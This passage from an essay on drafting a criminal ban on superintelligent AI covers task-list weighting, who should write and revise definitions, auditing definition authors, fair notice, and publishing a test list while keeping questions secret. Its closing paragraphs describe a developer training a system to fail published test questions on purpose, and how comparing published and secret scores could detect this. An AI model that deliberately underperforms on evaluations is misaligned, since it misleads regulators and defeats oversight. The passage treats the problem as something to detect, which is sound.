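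One reply is to fix the weights at a base year, as statisticians do in some price indices. If the statute uses prices from before the system's release, the share in the example stays at 60% even if prices later change. In 1996, American statisticians stopped using fixed base-year prices to measure economic growth, partly because old prices gave too much weight to computers, which had become much cheaper. For a ban, though, the old prices are useful because they show how much human work the machine has taken over.

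But base-year weights leave out new work, which had no price in the base year. Suppose that ten years later new kinds of work make up a fifth of the economy and the system can do none of them. On the old list it still scores 60%. If the list is updated to give new work a fifth of the weight, the system scores 0.8 × 60%, or 48%. Someone also has to choose the base year. A company whose earlier models had driven down the price of translation would prefer a recent year, because translation would then count for less.

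### Who should write the list

A legislature has the best claim to decide what deserves a prison sentence, but it acts slowly. S. 2938 gives the U.S. Congress almost complete control over the bill's definitions. Under the published text, the Secretary of Energy may propose a new definition of an "advanced" system to replace the limit of 10^26 training operations. The new definition takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution approving it, which needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The bill has no such procedure for its definition of superintelligence, so Congress would have to pass an ordinary amendment to change that definition. The Secretary must send Congress an updated plan for regulating advanced AI every year, and the program ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

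These rules protect developers from a Secretary who wants to move the line for political reasons. But training methods improve so quickly that a two-year delay in Congress could leave the compute threshold badly out of date. The yearly adjustments in the Sanders and Casar bill would be faster.

An agency can act faster than Congress and employ specialists. Federal drug law already lets the Attorney General temporarily add a new drug to a list that carries criminal penalties, to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The Supreme Court upheld this power in *Touby v. United States* (1991). An agency might also be able to add a newly discovered ability to a ban, if Congress told it what danger to look for. However, experts may disagree about whether a system has an ability, whereas chemists can tell whether a powder contains a banned drug.

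It matters whether an agency knows what its list is used for. The immigration authorities use O*NET to help decide whether a job normally requires a degree, which affects who can get certain work visas. In July 2026 O*NET moved computer systems analysts from the category for jobs that typically need vocational training or a two-year degree to the one for jobs that typically need a four-year degree. The National Law Review's *DOL Raises the Bar for Computer Systems Analysts* advises employers to cite the change in visa applications, because officials had sometimes used the old category as a reason to refuse them. If a ban referred to "the current version of O*NET", O*NET's staff could accidentally make an AI system illegal with a similar update.

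An expert panel could supply the technical judgement that legislators lack, but the SSA's panel shows that outside experts can be the wrong experts. A lot of money can also depend on a panel's verdict. Under an agreement OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, an independent panel had to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had built AGI. A positive verdict would have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise have lasted until 2030. The announcement did not define AGI or name the panel's members.

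The companies changed the agreement again in April 2026, so that OpenAI's payments run until 2030 regardless of its technical progress. That removed the panel's most valuable decision, apparently before it had judged any system. Even with excellent lawyers, the companies chose a date over a definition, because checking a date doesn't take an expert. A law against superintelligence can't rely on a date, since nobody knows when such a system will arrive.

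Developers know their systems best, but they also have the most to gain from a convenient definition. According to a 2024 report by The Information, an earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft treated AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. That threshold is easy to check but has little to do with intelligence. Companies' definitions can also reach legislators indirectly. The North Dakota Legislative Council's *Artificial Intelligence Study* (2026), a background memo for a state committee, cites an IBM web page for its account of AGI and superintelligence. IBM's page may be reasonable, but state legislators could end up starting from an AI company's definition.

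### Checking the author as well as the list

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes auditing the people behind a definition separately from its technical merits. The audit covers who wrote the definition, who may revise it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify this, and who gains from a particular verdict. Aguilera Briones compares a definition from an interested company to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which is suspect even if its technical content is good. He uses "definitional sovereignty" to mean a government's ability to contest, certify and revise definitions taken from elsewhere.

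The table applies most of these questions to definitions and tests that a drafter might use.

| Definition or test | Author | Author's stake in the verdict | Who certifies | Who may revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Advanced" system in S. 2938 | two senators | political | nobody named, but a developer can count operations | the Secretary proposes, Congress approves |
| Superintelligence in S. 2938 | two senators | political | nobody named | Congress |
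| O*NET's tasks | Department of Labor | little, since it wrote them for other purposes | nobody yet | the department, with each release |
| GDPval | OpenAI | sells some of the systems tested | experts recruited for the test | OpenAI |
| AGI in the 2025 agreement | OpenAI and Microsoft | large payments | independent panel | the two companies |

The audit would have exposed the weakness of the OpenAI and Microsoft agreement, which was that the parties could change the contract so that the independent panel's verdict no longer mattered. The audit is less good at detecting incompetence. The SSA's panel had no obvious stake in the result but lacked relevant skills, and none of the five questions covers skills. An author with a stake may also produce the better test. OpenAI paid for GDPval's realistic tasks, while O*NET's more neutral descriptions are too general to use as test questions.

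A drafter could divide the work so that Congress sets the purpose and threshold, an agency writes the tasks, and an outside body certifies the results. No participant could then change the definition alone, but any of them could delay a revision.

### Fair notice

The US Constitution requires criminal laws to give people fair notice of what they forbid and to be clear enough to prevent arbitrary enforcement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that imposed longer sentences on people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine an ordinary case of each crime and decide whether it was risky enough, but the law did not say how much risk was enough. The Court held that these two uncertainties together made that part of the law too vague.

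Under a ban based on "a broad range of domains or tasks", a judge would have to imagine a list of tasks and then decide how many of them make a broad range. Naming a list removes the first uncertainty, and a numerical threshold removes the second. To know where the line is, a developer would also need to know what counts as one task, how tasks are weighted, how scores are averaged, what standard of human performance applies and how the test is conducted.

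Companies also need timely notice of a revision. The Constitution forbids Congress to punish an act that was legal when someone did it, so a revision could not make last year's legal training run a crime. The case is harder when a company starts training a model in January, when the list permits it, and is still training when a new list takes effect in March. The law could apply the new list only to training that starts after it takes effect, but companies might then rush to start large runs before every revision. Or it could apply the new list to everyone after a grace period long enough for a company to test its model and, if necessary, shut it down safely.

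Federal agencies that adopt an outside standard by reference must name a particular edition, and later editions have no effect until the agency adopts them. A ban could follow the same rule for O*NET. Developers would know which list applied, and a change to the entry for systems analysts could not immediately make anyone's conduct a crime.

### Publishing the list without giving away the test

A public list gives developers notice, but a dishonest developer could use it to choose which tasks to train a model to fail. Driving examiners deal with a similar problem by publishing the skills a learner needs and the faults that lead to failure, but not the exact route. An AI regulator could likewise publish the list of tasks, the weights, the marking rules and some examples, but keep the test questions secret. S. 2938 goes some way towards this. Its testing program would be classified, but according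 to the bill text from the U.S. Congress, developers would get a formal report on the risks that evaluators found.

Tax authorities will tell a taxpayer in advance how the law applies to a planned transaction. Developers would need something similar under a criminal ban, preferably before they finished training. An AI regulator could test early versions of a model and give its developer a written ruling. A developer who relied on an honest ruling would be hard to convict of recklessness.

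Comparing scores on published and secret questions can also reveal some cheating. Suppose a system correctly answers 30% of 400 published questions and 55% of 400 secret ones of the same kind and difficulty. The gap is too large to be chance, so the regulator would have good reason to suspect that the developer had trained the system to fail the published questions. The comparison would not catch a developer who trained the system to do badly at a whole kind of task, because the system would then fail the secret questions too.
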